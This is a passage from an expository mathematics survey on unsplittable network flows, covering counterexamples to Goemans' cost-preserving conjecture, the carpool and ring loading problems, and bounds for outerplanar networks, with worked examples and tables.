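No state can get too far ahead, because it was eligible for its last term and so was ahead by at most the length of that term afterwards. Now suppose that after some term $t$, a state is behind by more than the longest term. Some other state must then be ahead, and its deadline was later than $t$ when the algorithm last chose it. Let $t'$ be the last term for which the algorithm chose a state with a deadline later than $t$. The states with deadlines up to $t$ were not eligible for term $t'$, or the algorithm would have chosen one of them, so each had served more time than its entitlement. All terms after $t'$ went to these states, yet by term $t$ none of them is ahead. Their combined entitlement must have grown by more than the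 total length of those terms, which is impossible because the entitlements of all states together grow by exactly that length.

Liu and Reis apply the theorem to machines that close at different times, where a job can use any machine still open when it arrives. For $m$ machines, their algorithm comes within a factor of $3 - \frac{1}{m-1}$ of the shortest possible maximum flow time. Assigning each job to the open machine with the least work left can do much worse. Suppose the machines close in quick succession, and a batch of jobs totaling 1 hour of work arrives just before each closing. This rule spreads every batch over all open machines, so the last machine gets a share of each. With 100 machines, some job finishes about 5.2 hours after it arrives, although every job could finish within an hour if each batch went to the machine about to close.

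Rohwedder's scheduling problem also includes jobs that can run on only some machines. In the corresponding version of the chairman problem, a car pool chooses each day's driver from the people in the car that day. If all days count equally, Tijdeman's method still gives an error below 1. Liu and Reis conjectured that if days have different weights, the error can stay within the largest weight. This *weighted carpool conjecture* is a special case of the two-sided conjecture without costs, and it would have been enough to prove the factor of 3 in Rohwedder's scheduling problem.

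They made another conjecture, in which anyone can drive on any day but the weight of a day depends on the driver, just as a job may take longer on one machine than on another. Bérczi and colleagues report that Angus Muffatti disproved it in 2026 with the help of AI. His disproof did not affect the two-sided conjecture, in which a demand has the same size on every path.

### The version without costs fails too

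The paper by Bérczi and colleagues is mainly about a similar positive result. Suppose the links of an undirected network have weights and can be divided into $k$ spanning trees, each of which connects all vertices without forming a cycle. Then we can choose the trees so that the total weights of any two differ by at most the weight of the heaviest link. Earlier work implied this for spanning trees, and Bérczi and colleagues proved it for all matroids, a general class of structures whose *bases* play the role of spanning trees. As in the chairman problem, a known result for equal weights extends to arbitrary ones, with the largest weight as the bound.

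For flows this pattern breaks down. In the smallest network of their first counterexample, the largest demand is 32, but every unsplittable flow changes the load on some arc by at least 33. The network has five *central* terminals with demand 32 and four identical parts. Each part has three terminals of its own: $A$ and $B$ with demand 32, and $M$ with demand 22. Two chains of three arcs, left and right, lead from the source into each part. Each of the part's own terminals can use either chain, and a central terminal can use any chain in the network. The fractional flow divides the demands as follows:

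| Demand | Left chain | Right chain |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 10 | 22 |
| $B$ | 22 | 10 |
| $M$ | 11 | 11 |
| Central terminals | 20 | 20 |

The first arc of the right chain carries all four amounts, a total of 63. The flow to $B$ then branches off, leaving 53 on the second arc. The flow to the central terminals branches off next, leaving 33 on the third arc for $A$ and $M$. The left chain is the same with $A$ and $B$ exchanged.

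If two central demands used the same chain, the branch to the central terminals would carry 64 units instead of 20, a change of 44. So the five central demands must use different chains. As there are only four parts, both chains of some part carry a central demand. By symmetry, we can assume that $M$ uses the left chain in this part. There are three cases:

- If $B$ uses the left chain, its second arc carries 32 + 22 + 32 = 86 units instead of 53.
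- If $B$ uses the right chain and $A$ the left, the third arc of the right chain carries nothing instead of 33.
- If $A$ and $B$ both use the right chain, its first arc carries 3·32 = 96 units instead of 63.

In every case, the load on some arc changes by 33. In the second case, no arc in this part gains more than 23 units, so only the limit on losses fails. With $k$ parts instead of four, the largest demand is $8k$ and the unavoidable change is $9k - 3$, so the ratio of this change to the largest demand approaches 9/8 as $k$ grows. The network does not contradict the earlier theorems, since 32 is not a multiple of 22 and, by the planar theorem, the network cannot be planar.

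A second counterexample disproves the weighted carpool conjecture. In scheduling terms, its smallest case has 13 machines and 24 jobs in four blocks of six. The longest job takes 43 hours, but every assignment has an error of at least 44 hours at some point. One machine takes part in all four blocks. In each block, its fractional share is 27 hours of each of two 43-hour jobs, or 54 hours in total. If it gets both jobs in any block, some other machine in that block has an error of at least 44 hours. Otherwise, it falls at least 11 hours behind in each block and is at least 44 hours behind after all four. In larger cases, the ratio of the error to the longest job approaches 11/10.

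Bérczi and colleagues used the AI models GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Pro and Opus 5 to look for proofs and counterexamples. The models found both counterexamples, which the researchers then simplified.

The carpool counterexample rules out Rohwedder's approach to getting a factor of 3, but an algorithm with that factor may still exist. A weaker form of the two-sided conjecture would still give a constant factor. Bérczi and colleagues ask whether there is always an unsplittable flow that changes every load by at most $2d_{\max}$. If an efficient algorithm could find one, Rohwedder's argument would give a factor of 5 for the scheduling problem. The theorem of Swamy and colleagues would then give cost-preserving unsplittable flows that change each load by at most $4d_{\max}$. Nobody has yet proved such a bound with any fixed multiple of $d_{\max}$, even for the carpool problem.

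## What happens with several sources?

When all goods come from one source, goods bound for different terminals are interchangeable. If the deliveries for two customers pass through the same town, we can swap the routes they took to get there without changing any load. The 1999 algorithm relies on this whenever it moves a terminal back along an arc. But if the two customers ordered from different depots, the swap would bring each of them goods from the wrong depot.

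Debgupta and colleagues point out that no bound like $d_{\max}$ holds on all networks when the pairs of sources and terminals are fixed. For general networks, Raghavan and Thompson showed in 1987 that choosing paths at random keeps the congestion within a logarithmic factor of the optimum if every arc can carry more than the largest demand. Much better bounds are possible if any source may supply any terminal, or if the network has a simple shape, such as a ring.

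### When any source may supply any terminal

Suppose depots $s_1$ and $s_2$ hold 6 and 4 tonnes, and customers $t_1$ and $t_2$ need 5 tonnes each. At least one customer must receive goods from both depots, because whole orders of 5 tonnes cannot add up to 6. Debgupta and colleagues therefore allow one path for each source–terminal pair and let the amounts on these paths vary. They call such a plan an *unsplittable transshipment*. A fractional transshipment $x$ only has to use up every supply and meet every demand.

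Debgupta and colleagues proved that one can efficiently turn any fractional transshipment $x$ into an unsplittable transshipment $y$ with

$$y(a) < x(a) + d_{\max} \qquad \text{for every arc } a.$$

With one source, this is the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans theorem. Reversing all arcs exchanges supplies and demands, so if the largest supply is smaller than $d_{\max}$, it can replace $d_{\max}$ in the bound.

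If we add a super-source $s^*$, with an arc to each depot that carries the depot's supply, and run the 1999 algorithm, it may shift flow between the new arcs. The amounts the depots send out then no longer match their supplies.

Suppose $s_1$ sends 3 tonnes to each customer and $s_2$ sends 2 tonnes to each. The algorithm can first shift 2 tonnes around the cycle through both depots and both customers. Now $s_1$ sends 1 tonne to $t_1$ and 5 to $t_2$, while $s_2$ sends 4 tonnes to $t_1$. Then $t_2$ moves back to $s_1$ and on to $s^*$. The only remaining cycle runs through $s^*$, and shifting 1 tonne around it would make $s_2$ deliver 5 tonnes when it has only 4. The modified algorithm instead splits $t_1$'s order into 1 tonne from $s_1$ and 4 tonnes from $s_2$.

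The modified algorithm generally shifts flow only around cycles that avoid $s^*$. Suppose the search has reached a junction $w$ along an arc $a'$, and every backward route from $w$ along other arcs reaches $s^*$ before it can turn forwards. Apart from $s^*$, the vertices on these routes form a tree in which all flow runs towards $w$. Each source in the tree has only one path to each terminal there, so the algorithm can leave the flow unchanged and divide the demands among the sources. Only the flow on $a'$ comes from outside the tree. The algorithm splits exactly that amount off a larger demand at $w$ and moves it back across $a'$. It then deletes $a'$ and the tree's arcs.

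The overload stays below $d_{\max}$ for nearly the same reason as before, except that parts of several demands may now cross a singular arc together before it disappears. All this flow follows a single path to the next vertex with a terminal, and some terminal there has a demand at least as large as the flow arriving along that path. The last crossing therefore adds at most $d_{\max}$.

The resulting plan uses at most as many paths as the number of sources plus the number of terminals, minus one, which is three in the example. Serving the terminals in rounds is harder than with one source, because supplies used in one round are no longer available in the next. Debgupta and colleagues use six rounds if every arc can carry three times the largest demand, $d_{\max}$. They leave open whether any fixed number of rounds is enough if the smallest capacity is only $d_{\max}$.

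Running the shifts in the opposite direction limits losses instead of gains, an idea that Debgupta and colleagues credit to Rohwedder and Svensson. They also conjectured that some unsplittable transshipment meets both limits. With one source, this is the two-sided conjecture without costs, so the counterexample by Bérczi and colleagues disproves it too.

### Fixed pairs on a ring

In the 1990s, telephone companies built optical networks as rings, so that most traffic could go the other way round if a link failed. Each demand connects a fixed pair of nodes and has to travel either clockwise or counterclockwise. A link's load is the total traffic it carries in both directions. Cosares and Saniee named the problem of choosing a direction for each demand the *ring loading problem*.

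On a ring with nodes 1, 2, 3 and 4, suppose there is a demand of 2 between nodes 1 and 3 and another of 2 between nodes 2 and 4. Sending half of each demand each way puts a load of 2 on every link. In each of the four unsplittable routings, the two demands share exactly one link, which then carries 4. The overload is therefore 2, which equals $d_{\max}$, whereas with one source there is always an unsplittable routing that keeps the overload below $d_{\max}$.

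A ring with six nodes illustrates how to choose directions. The demands are 4 between nodes 1 and 4, 4 between nodes 2 and 5, and 2 between nodes 3 and 6. The split routing sends 1 unit of the first demand clockwise and 3 counterclockwise, and divides each of the other two demands equally between the two directions.

Schrijver, Seymour and Winkler (1998) used a running total to choose each demand's direction. The total starts at $d_{\max}/2$, which is 2 here. Sending a demand clockwise adds the part of it that previously went counterclockwise, and sending it counterclockwise subtracts the part that previously went clockwise. Each choice must keep the total between 0 and $d_{\max}$, which is always possible for the same reason as with the running differences on planar networks.

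Here the first demand must go counterclockwise, which lowers the total from 2 to 1, since the other option would raise it to 5. The second must go clockwise, which raises the total to 3. The third can go either way, for a final total of 2 or 4:

| Link | Split routing | Third demand counterclockwise | Third demand clockwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2–3 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 3–4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
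| 4–5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 5–6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 6–1 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The largest overload is 2 in one case and 4 in the other. To see why the final total matters, let $p_k$ be the total after $k$ of the $m$ demands. The load on the link from node $k$ to node $k+1$ changes by

$$(p_k - p_0) - (p_m - p_k) \;=\; 2p_k - p_0 - p_m,$$

because the first $k$ demands use this link when they go clockwise and the others use it when they go counterclockwise. The load on the opposite link changes by the same amount with the opposite sign. With $p_0 = d_{\max}/2$ and all totals between 0 and $d_{\max}$, no load changes by more than $1.5\,d_{\max}$. If the final total were always the mirror image of the starting one, $p_m = d_{\max} - p_0$, the limit would be $d_{\max}$.

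This numbering assumes that every two demands cross, as they do here. If two demands could use paths that share no link, one can move flow onto those paths, without raising any load, until at least one demand is no longer split.

### Why the largest demand is not enough

Schrijver, Seymour and Winkler believed that the best unsplittable routing never has a maximum load more than $d_{\max}$ above that of the best split routing. They had no proof, but wrote that "even though the mathematics refuses to cooperate, we guarantee" it. Skutella (2014), in *A note on the ring loading problem*, disproved this with eight crossing demands of at most 10:

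| Demand | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwise | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Counterclockwise | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

The two parts of each demand are both odd or both even, and the clockwise parts add up to 33, so any unsplittable routing changes the load on every link by an odd number. None of the 256 possible routings keeps every overload to 9 or less, so each one overloads some link by at least 11, or $1.1\,d_{\max}$. Skutella then added ten short demands to even out the loads. With these added, the best split routing puts 39 units on every link, while the best unsplittable routing puts 50 on some link.

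The example came from a computer search through hundreds of millions of similar cases. Bruce Shepherd had noted that the ring conjecture resembled Goemans' conjecture, but Skutella saw no reason at the time to doubt Goemans' conjecture.

Skutella also lowered the upper bound from $1.5\,d_{\max}$ to $\tfrac{19}{14}d_{\max}$, about $1.36\,d_{\max}$, by comparing running totals with different starting points. Where two totals come close, one can switch from the first to the second, which gives more control over the final total. *An Improved Upper Bound for the Ring Loading Problem* (Däubel, 2019) refined this method to lower the upper bound to $1.3\,d_{\max}$. Däubel's computations also indicate that an overload of $d_{\max}$ is enough for up to six crossing demands, while seven can require $\tfrac{19}{18}d_{\max}$. Skutella conjectured that $1.1\,d_{\max}$ is always enough, but this remains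 open.

If links have costs, Swamy and colleagues guarantee a cost-preserving routing with an overload of at most $\tfrac{13}{5}d_{\max}$, twice Däubel's bound. Their method for adding cost guarantees also needs a limit on how much load a link can lose. On a ring with crossing demands, the overload bound already implies this limit, because every demand uses exactly one of two opposite links. Their loads always add up to the total demand, so one link can lose only what the other gains. If the cost may double, the same method lowers the overload bound to $1.95\,d_{\max}$.

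### Rings with chords

A network is *outerplanar* if one can draw it without crossings and with every node on the outer boundary. A ring with non-crossing chords is an example. A theorem of Okamura and Seymour implies that the cut condition guarantees a fractional flow on such a network, even with fixed pairs.

Shapley and Shmoys showed in 2024 that an overload proportional to $d_{\max}$ times the logarithm of the number of faces is enough, where a face is a region enclosed by links. Alemán-Espinosa and Kumar (2025), in *Unsplittable Multicommodity Flows in Outerplanar Graphs*, replaced this with a fixed limit of $3.6\,d_{\max}$. They use *pinning*, which forces the path for a demand between $s$ and $t$ through $u$ by replacing the demand with two of the same size, one from $s$ to $u$ and one from $u$ to $t$. The 1999 algorithm also pins a demand whenever it moves a terminal back.

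Their algorithm pins demands until each one connects the two ends of a link. It treats each face in turn as a ring loading problem, which may add up to $1.3\,d_{\max}$ to the capacity of each link around that face. A chord borders two faces, so its capacity may grow by up to $2.6\,d_{\max}$. Choosing the final paths adds at most another $d_{\max}$.

Alemán Espinosa and Schlomberg (2026), in *Pinning on Tight Cuts*, lowered the limit to $2\,d_{\max}$ by dividing the network along a *tight* cut, whose capacity equals the total demand that must cross it. Those demands fill the cut completely, so a demand with both ends on one side cannot leave that side and return. The algorithm solves two smaller problems:

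1. It sets aside the demands within one side $S$, replaces the links in $S$ by a path along the outer boundary with enough capacity, and finds an unsplittable flow. This fixes all routes outside $S$.
2. It restores $S$ and the demands within it. Each piece of a route that passed through $S$ becomes a new demand between the piece's two ends, and the algorithm finds paths for all these demands inside $S$.

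Repeating this eventually leaves only rings. The older running-total method is more useful on rings than Däubel's, although its general limit is $1.5\,d_{\max}$, because the link where the numbering ends changes by only $p_m - p_0$, which is at most $d_{\max}/2$. The algorithm can choose this link freely, and it chooses the one where the two smaller problems meet. A chord there may gain $1.5\,d_{\max}$ from one problem and $0.5\,d_{\max}$ from the other, for a total of $2\,d_{\max}$. Links on the outer boundary gain at most $1.5\,d_{\max}$.

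Alemán Espinosa and Schlomberg also proved that no limit below $\tfrac43 d_{\max}$ works for all outerplanar networks. Their examples attach four chains of $n$ small rings to a central ring. Let $r = n/(1+3n)$. Each small ring has two demands of size 1 and one of size $2r$. If the two larger demands go opposite ways round the ring, they share two links of capacity $1+r$, and the smaller demand must use one of these links. That link then carries $2+2r$, which exceeds its capacity by $1+r$.

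To avoid this, both larger demands must go the same way. The capacities force them towards the central ring in every small ring, or some link again has an overload of at least $1+r$. Two crossing demands of 1 on the central ring must also pass one of the four chains together. If they both use the link where that chain is attached, that link carries 4 units but has a capacity of $3-r$. If one of them detours through the chain, another link has at least the same overload. For $n = 4$, the overload is $17/13 \approx 1.31$, already more than any ring requires, and it approaches $4/3$ as $n$ grows.

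These networks are undirected. For directed series–parallel networks, Majthoub Almoghrabi and colleagues proved that the overload can be kept below $d_{\max}$ for fixed pairs, even with costs, but neither result implies the other. Alemán Espinosa and Schlomberg also report that an overload of at most $2\,d_{\max}$ is achievable in undirected networks that remain planar when each demand is drawn as an extra link. Some of these networks require at least $1.5\,d_{\max}$. It is still open whether any fixed multiple of $d_{\max}$ is enough for all planar networks in which only the ends of the demands have to lie on a common face.

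## How does the seven-vertex counterexample work?

In Rybin's network, each of three terminals has one zero-cost path from the source and one with positive cost. The fractional flow splits every demand between its two paths. An admissible unsplittable flow can use at most one of the three zero-cost paths, because using any two overloads some arc by more than the largest demand. At least two demands must therefore take their positive-cost paths, which makes the total cost slightly higher than that of the fractional flow.

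### The instance

A chain of three arcs leads from the source $s$ through $u$ and $v$ to $w$. Each free path follows this chain and leaves it at $v$ or $w$, while each paid path takes a shortcut. The terminals $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$ have demands 15, 10 and 15, so $d_{\max} = 15$.

| Terminal | Demand | Free path | Flow on it | Paid path | Flow on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t_1$ | 15 | $s \to u \to v \to t_1$ | 5 | $s \to t_1$ | 10 |
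| $t_2$ | 10 | $s \to u \to v \to w \to t_2$ | 4 | $s \to t_2$ | 6 |
| $t_3$ | 15 | $s \to u \to v \to w \to t_3$ | 5 | $s \to u \to t_3$ | 10 |

These flows add up to the following loads on the nine arcs. The last column is the most that an admissible flow may put on each arc, which is 15 more than the fractional load.

| Arc | Cost per unit | Fractional load | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(s,u)$ | 0 | 24 | 39 |
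| $(u,v)$ | 0 | 14 | 29 |
| $(v,w)$ | 0 | 9 | 24 |
| $(v,t_1)$ | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| $(w,t_2)$ | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| $(w,t_3)$ | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| $(s,t_1)$ | 2 | 10 | 25 |
| $(s,t_2)$ | 3 | 6 | 21 |
| $(u,t_3)$ | 2 | 10 | 25 |

Only three arcs have nonzero cost, so the fractional flow costs 2·10 + 3·6 + 2·10 = 58. For each terminal, sending the whole demand along the path that uses one of these arcs costs 30, since 15·2 = 10·3 = 30.

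### All eight routings

With two paths for each of three terminals, there are only eight unsplittable flows:

| Terminals on free paths | Load on $(s,u)$ | Load on $(u,v)$ | Load on $(v,w)$ | Largest overload on any arc | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 15 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 90 |
| $t_1$ | 30 | 15 | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| $t_2$ | 25 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| $t_3$ | 15 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 60 |
| $t_1$ and $t_2$ | 40 | 25 | 10 | 16 | 30 |
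| $t_1$ and $t_3$ | 30 | 30 | 15 | 16 | 30 |
| $t_2$ and $t_3$ | 25 | 25 | 25 | 16 | 30 |
| all three | 40 | 40 | 25 | 26 | 0 |

The first four routings are admissible, and the lowest cost among them is 60. The other four are cost-preserving, but each overloads some arc by at least 16. No routing is both admissible and cost-preserving, so Goemans' conjecture is false.

Each pair of free paths breaks the limit on a different arc of the chain. If $t_1$ and $t_2$ use their free paths, $(s,u)$ carries 40 units, but its limit is 39. This total includes all of $t_3$'s demand, because both paths to $t_3$ start with this arc. The pair $t_1$ and $t_3$ puts 30 units on $(u,v)$, where the limit is 29, and the pair $t_2$ and $t_3$ puts 25 on $(v,w)$, where the limit is 24. The six arcs outside the chain never exceed their limits, because each belongs to only one path and can gain at most one demand.

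### Why the fractional flow is cheaper

The fractional flow sends a third of $t_1$'s demand along the free path, two fifths of $t_2$'s and a third of $t_3$'s. Together these shares make

$$\tfrac13 + \tfrac25 + \tfrac13 \;=\; \tfrac{16}{15}$$

of a free path, slightly more than the one that an admissible routing can use. Since a whole demand costs 30 on any paid path, the fractional flow costs 30·(3 − 16/15) = 58, while an admissible routing costs at least 30·(3 − 1) = 60.

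Each admissible unsplittable flow uses at most one free path, so any convex combination of these flows uses at most one on average. The fractional flow's use of free paths adds up to 16/15, so it is not such a combination. With the costs of 2, 3 and 2, every admissible unsplittable flow costs more than the fractional flow.

The free flows must be small enough that two whole demands on free paths exceed the limit, but large enough that their shares add up to more than 1. These conditions could not both hold if all three flows counted on a single arc. For every pair of demands to conflict there, the total free flow would have to be less than the smallest demand, so the shares would add up to less than 1.

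Rybin's network avoids this because two of the conflicts involve only part of the free flow. The free flow to $t_1$ leaves the chain at $v$, so it doesn't matter on $(v,w)$. The free flow to $t_3$ doesn't matter on $(s,u)$, because the demand of $t_3$ crosses that arc whichever path it takes. The total free flow can therefore be 14, above the smallest demand of 10.

The counterexample therefore depends on the positive-cost path to $t_3$ starting at $u$. Suppose we replace $(u,t_3)$ by an arc from $s$ to $t_3$ with the same cost. The fractional load on $(s,u)$ falls from 24 to 14, and the limit falls from 39 to 29. Routing the demands of $t_1$ and $t_2$ along their zero-cost paths now puts only 25 units on $(s,u)$. That routing is admissible and costs 30, so the instance no longer contradicts the conjecture.

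Ge and colleagues examined all such variations. Without the three paid arcs, the network is a tree with a single path to each terminal. They added to this tree at most one shortcut per terminal, each starting at an earlier vertex on the terminal's path. With fewer than three shortcuts, the conjecture holds for all demands, flows and costs. Three shortcuts can be placed in 12 ways, if we treat $t_2$ and $t_3$ as interchangeable, and only Rybin's placement allows a counterexample. In six of the others, $t_1$ and $t_3$ can never conflict as a pair. In the remaining five, if every pair conflicts, the free flow is too small for the shares to exceed 1.

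### Which demands and flows work

On Rybin's network, Ge and colleagues found an exact criterion. Let the demands be $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, and let $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ be the amounts that the fractional flow sends along the free paths. Some choice of nonnegative arc costs gives a counterexample exactly when

$$\begin{aligned}
d_1 + d_2 &> f_1 + f_2 + d_{\max},\\
d_1 + d_3 &> f_1 + f_2 + f_3 + d_{\max},\\
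d_2 + d_3 &> f_2 + f_3 + d_{\max},\\
\frac{f_1}{d_1} + \frac{f_2}{d_2} + \frac{f_3}{d_3} &> 1.
\end{aligned}$$

The first three inequalities describe the conflicts on $(s,u)$, $(u,v)$ and $(v,w)$, and the last is about the shares. In Rybin's instance, the four inequalities are 25 > 24, 30 > 29, 25 > 24 and 16/15 > 1.

If all four hold, we can choose the costs so that routing a whole demand along any paid path costs the same, and the argument above applies. The proof that all four are necessary uses the fact that the shares of two conflicting terminals add up to less than 1. This is because their free flows add up to less than the sum of their demands minus $d_{\max}$, and that bound is at most the smaller of the two demands.

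Now suppose that only one or two of the three pairs conflict. Then one terminal, say $t_i$, belongs to every conflicting pair. Draw a random number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, as in the proof for series–parallel networks. Send $t_i$ along its free path if $\theta$ is less than its share, and send each other terminal along its free path if $\theta$ is at least 1 minus that terminal's share. Two conflicting terminals never use their free paths together, because their shares add up to less than 1. Every outcome is therefore admissible. The outcomes average to the fractional flow, so at least one of them is cost-preserving, whatever the costs.

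A similar average exists if no pair conflicts. If all three pairs conflict but the shares add up to at most 1, we can use each free path alone with probability equal to its share, and no free path the rest of the time. So a counterexample must have three conflicts and shares that add up to more than 1.

Ge and colleagues also worked out which demands allow suitable flows. The smallest demand must be at $t_2$, whose free flow counts on every arc of the chain. If $\rho$ is the smallest demand divided by the largest, and $\sigma$ the middle one divided by the largest, the condition is

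$$\tfrac12 < \rho < 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma > \frac{\rho^2}{3\rho - \rho^2 - 1}.$$

For $\rho = 2/3$, as in Rybin's instance, the middle demand must exceed 4/5 of the largest. No other value of $\rho$ allows a smaller middle demand. If the two largest demands are equal, any smallest demand strictly between half their value and their full value gives a counterexample. At either end of this range, each demand divides every larger one, so Skutella's theorem rules out a counterexample.

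Several integer examples in the same paper have smaller numbers than Rybin's. One has demands of 9, 7 and 9, free flows of 2, 4 and 2, and costs of 7, 9 and 7 per unit on the paid arcs. The fractional flow costs 125, while every admissible unsplittable flow costs at least 126.

### Other patterns of conflict

Three terminals that conflict in pairs form a triangle, but other patterns work too. In a nine-vertex network from Ge and colleagues, four terminals have demands of 13, 12, 10 and 13. The fourth terminal conflicts with the first and with the third. The first three can use any two of their free paths together, but not all three. An admissible routing can therefore use at most two of the four free paths, while the fractional shares add up to

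$$\tfrac{3}{13} + \tfrac{11}{12} + \tfrac{7}{10} + \tfrac{2}{13} \;=\; \tfrac{1561}{780} \;>\; 2.$$

Sending any demand entirely along its paid path costs 780. The fractional flow costs 1,559, and the cheapest admissible routing costs 1,560. Guided by the researchers' theory, ChatGPT found counterexamples on 2,535 networks with three to five terminals.

Afrasyab (2026), in *Independence-System Realisations in Single-Source Unsplittable Flow*, showed that load limits can enforce almost any pattern of conflicts. Given a list of forbidden sets, each containing at least two terminals, one can build a network in which an admissible routing can put a group of terminals on their free paths exactly when the group contains no forbidden set.

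Every terminal in this construction has demand 1, a private chain of free arcs and a direct paid arc. For each forbidden set $F$, there is an additional terminal, also with demand 1. Every path to it crosses a special arc on the chain of some member of $F$. If all members of $F$ use their chains, the additional demand must share one of these arcs with a member, for a load of 2. The fractional flow puts $\tfrac14 + \tfrac{1}{|F|}$ on that arc, at most 0.75, so the limit is at most 1.75. If some member of $F$ uses its paid arc instead, the additional demand can cross that member's chain without exceeding the limit.

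A suitable pattern of conflicts isn't enough to give a counterexample. All demands in this construction are equal, so Goemans' conjecture holds for it. Afrasyab also built networks with unequal demands whose conflicts form a ring with an odd number of terminals. For five terminals, the network has 31 vertices, and an admissible routing can use at most two of the five free paths, while the fractional shares add up to 205/102, slightly more than 2. But there is a cost-preserving routing with an overload of $\tfrac{79}{120}d_{\max}$, about $0.66\,d_{\max}$. It sends all five main demands along their paid arcs and lowers the cost of the additional demands by sending them along the empty chains. On longer rings, the overload needed in this family approaches $\tfrac12 d_{\max}$.

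### A computer-checked proof

The counterexample is small enough to check by hand, but an overlooked path could have allowed an admissible routing with a low enough cost to satisfy the conjecture. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) ruled this out in *A Formal Counterexample to the Cost-Preserving Single-Source Unsplittable Flow Conjecture* using Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic.

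They defined the network by its nine arcs and proved that each terminal has exactly the two paths in the table. They also proved that the fractional flow meets all demands and costs 58. *Theory Dinitz_Garg_Goemans_Counterexample* checks the eight routings case by case and shows that any admissible one uses at least two paid paths and so costs at least 60.

The proof covers both the strict and non-strict forms of the conjecture. Ramos and colleagues used AI to help write the proof, but its correctness depends only on Isabelle's check. Afrasyab confirmed the result separately with a program that derives all six paths from the list of arcs and uses exact fractions.

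### How it fits the theorems on special networks

Rybin's network is planar. Each terminal touches only two arcs, so we can replace it and its arcs with a single link between its two neighbours. The new links join $s$ to $v$ in place of $t_1$, $s$ to $w$ in place of $t_2$, and $u$ to $w$ in place of $t_3$. Together with the chain, they connect every two of the four vertices $s$, $u$, $v$ and $w$ exactly once. This graph, called $K_4$, can be drawn without crossings as a triangle with the fourth vertex in the middle, joined to each corner. Putting the terminals back on their links creates no crossings. Afrasyab describes the network as a subdivision of $K_4$.

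The same structure is why the theorem for series–parallel networks doesn't apply. We can reduce any series–parallel network to a single link by repeatedly merging two parallel links or removing a vertex that joins just two links. Neither step is possible in $K_4$, because no two vertices share more than one link and every vertex has three links. A series–parallel network therefore never contains a subdivision of $K_4$.

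Traub and colleagues' two theorems for planar acyclic networks apply to this instance, which is consistent with both. The first ignores costs and guarantees an unsplittable flow that changes every load by at most 15. Sending only $t_1$ along its free path gives such a flow, with a largest change of 10, but it costs 60. The second guarantees a cost-preserving unsplittable flow that changes every load by at most 30. Any routing with two free paths qualifies, since it costs 30 and changes no load by more than 16.

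So Goemans' conjecture fails even on planar acyclic networks, and with it the two-sided conjecture with costs.

The counterexample does not affect the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans theorem or the cost-preserving results for equal demands, demands that divide one another, two-layer networks and series–parallel networks. Skutella's weaker bounds for arbitrary demands also still hold.

Rybin's counterexample also leaves open whether a congestion factor of 2 is always possible within the budget when every arc can carry any single demand. The counterexample doesn't meet this condition, because eight of its nine arcs are too small for a demand of 15 when capacities equal the fractional loads.

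### How much overload does cost-preserving routing need?

Goemans' conjecture fails in Rybin's instance by one unit. An overload of 16 would allow a routing that costs only 30, so this instance needs an allowance of $\tfrac{16}{15}d_{\max}$, or about $1.07\,d_{\max}$. The example with demands of 9, 7 and 9 needs a larger allowance, because any two of its free paths overload an arc by 10, which is $\tfrac{10}{9}d_{\max}$, or about $1.11\,d_{\max}$.

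We can calculate how large an overload this network can require by allowing an overload of $\lambda d_{\max}$ and replacing $d_{\max}$ by $\lambda d_{\max}$ in the first three inequalities. The same proof shows that the four inequalities are necessary and sufficient for any $\lambda \ge 1$.

Take demands of 1, $\rho$ and 1, with free flows $f$, $g$ and $f$. The conditions become

$$f + g < 1 + \rho - \lambda, \qquad 2f + g < 2 - \lambda, \qquad 2f + \frac{g}{\rho} > 1.$$

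The shares are largest when $f$ and $g$ come as close as possible to both upper limits, at $f = 1 - \rho$ and $g = 2\rho - \lambda$. Substituting these values into the last condition gives

$$\lambda \;<\; 3\rho - 2\rho^2.$$

The right-hand side is largest at $\rho = 3/4$, where it equals 9/8. The free flows are then 1/4, 3/8 and 1/4, and their shares add up to 1, so flows just above these values give instances that need an overload as close to $\tfrac98 d_{\max}$ as we like. If the demands at $t_1$ and $t_3$ differ, the limit becomes $3\rho - \rho^2 - \rho^2/\sigma$, which is smaller. An overload of $\tfrac98 d_{\max}$ is therefore always enough on this network.

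For example, let the demands be 100, 75 and 100, with free flows of 25, 38 and 25. Let the costs per unit on the paid arcs be 3, 4 and 3, so that sending any whole demand along its paid path costs 300. The fractional flow costs 3·75 + 4·37 + 3·75 = 598. A routing with at most one free path costs at least 600, and any two free paths overload an arc by 112. Therefore, any routing that costs no more than the fractional flow overloads some arc by at least $1.12\,d_{\max}$.

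A planner could instead keep the overload within $d_{\max}$ and accept a higher cost. In Rybin's instance, this raises the cost from 58 to 60, or about 3.4%. If sending a whole demand along its paid path costs the same for every demand, the cheapest admissible routing costs $2/(3-\Sigma)$ times as much as the fractional flow, where $\Sigma$ is the sum of the shares. The first three inequalities keep $\Sigma$ below $4 - 2\sqrt2$, about 1.17, so the increase on this network is less than 9.4%. Demands of 10, 7 and 10 with free flows just below 3, 4 and 3 come close to this limit. Unequal costs on the paid paths cannot make the increase larger.

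These figures are limits for one small network, and larger networks might require more overload or a higher cost. No lower bound above $\tfrac98 d_{\max}$ appears to have been published for cost-preserving routing. The counterexample by Bérczi and colleagues also has a ratio of 9/8, but that ratio includes decreases in load as well as increases and ignores cost, so it is not a bound of this kind.

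Nobody has proved that any fixed multiple of $d_{\max}$ is enough for every network, and Swamy and colleagues wrote that such a proof would be a breakthrough. For planar acyclic networks, the smallest sufficient multiple is between 9/8 and 2.

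## Why did the conjecture stay open so long?

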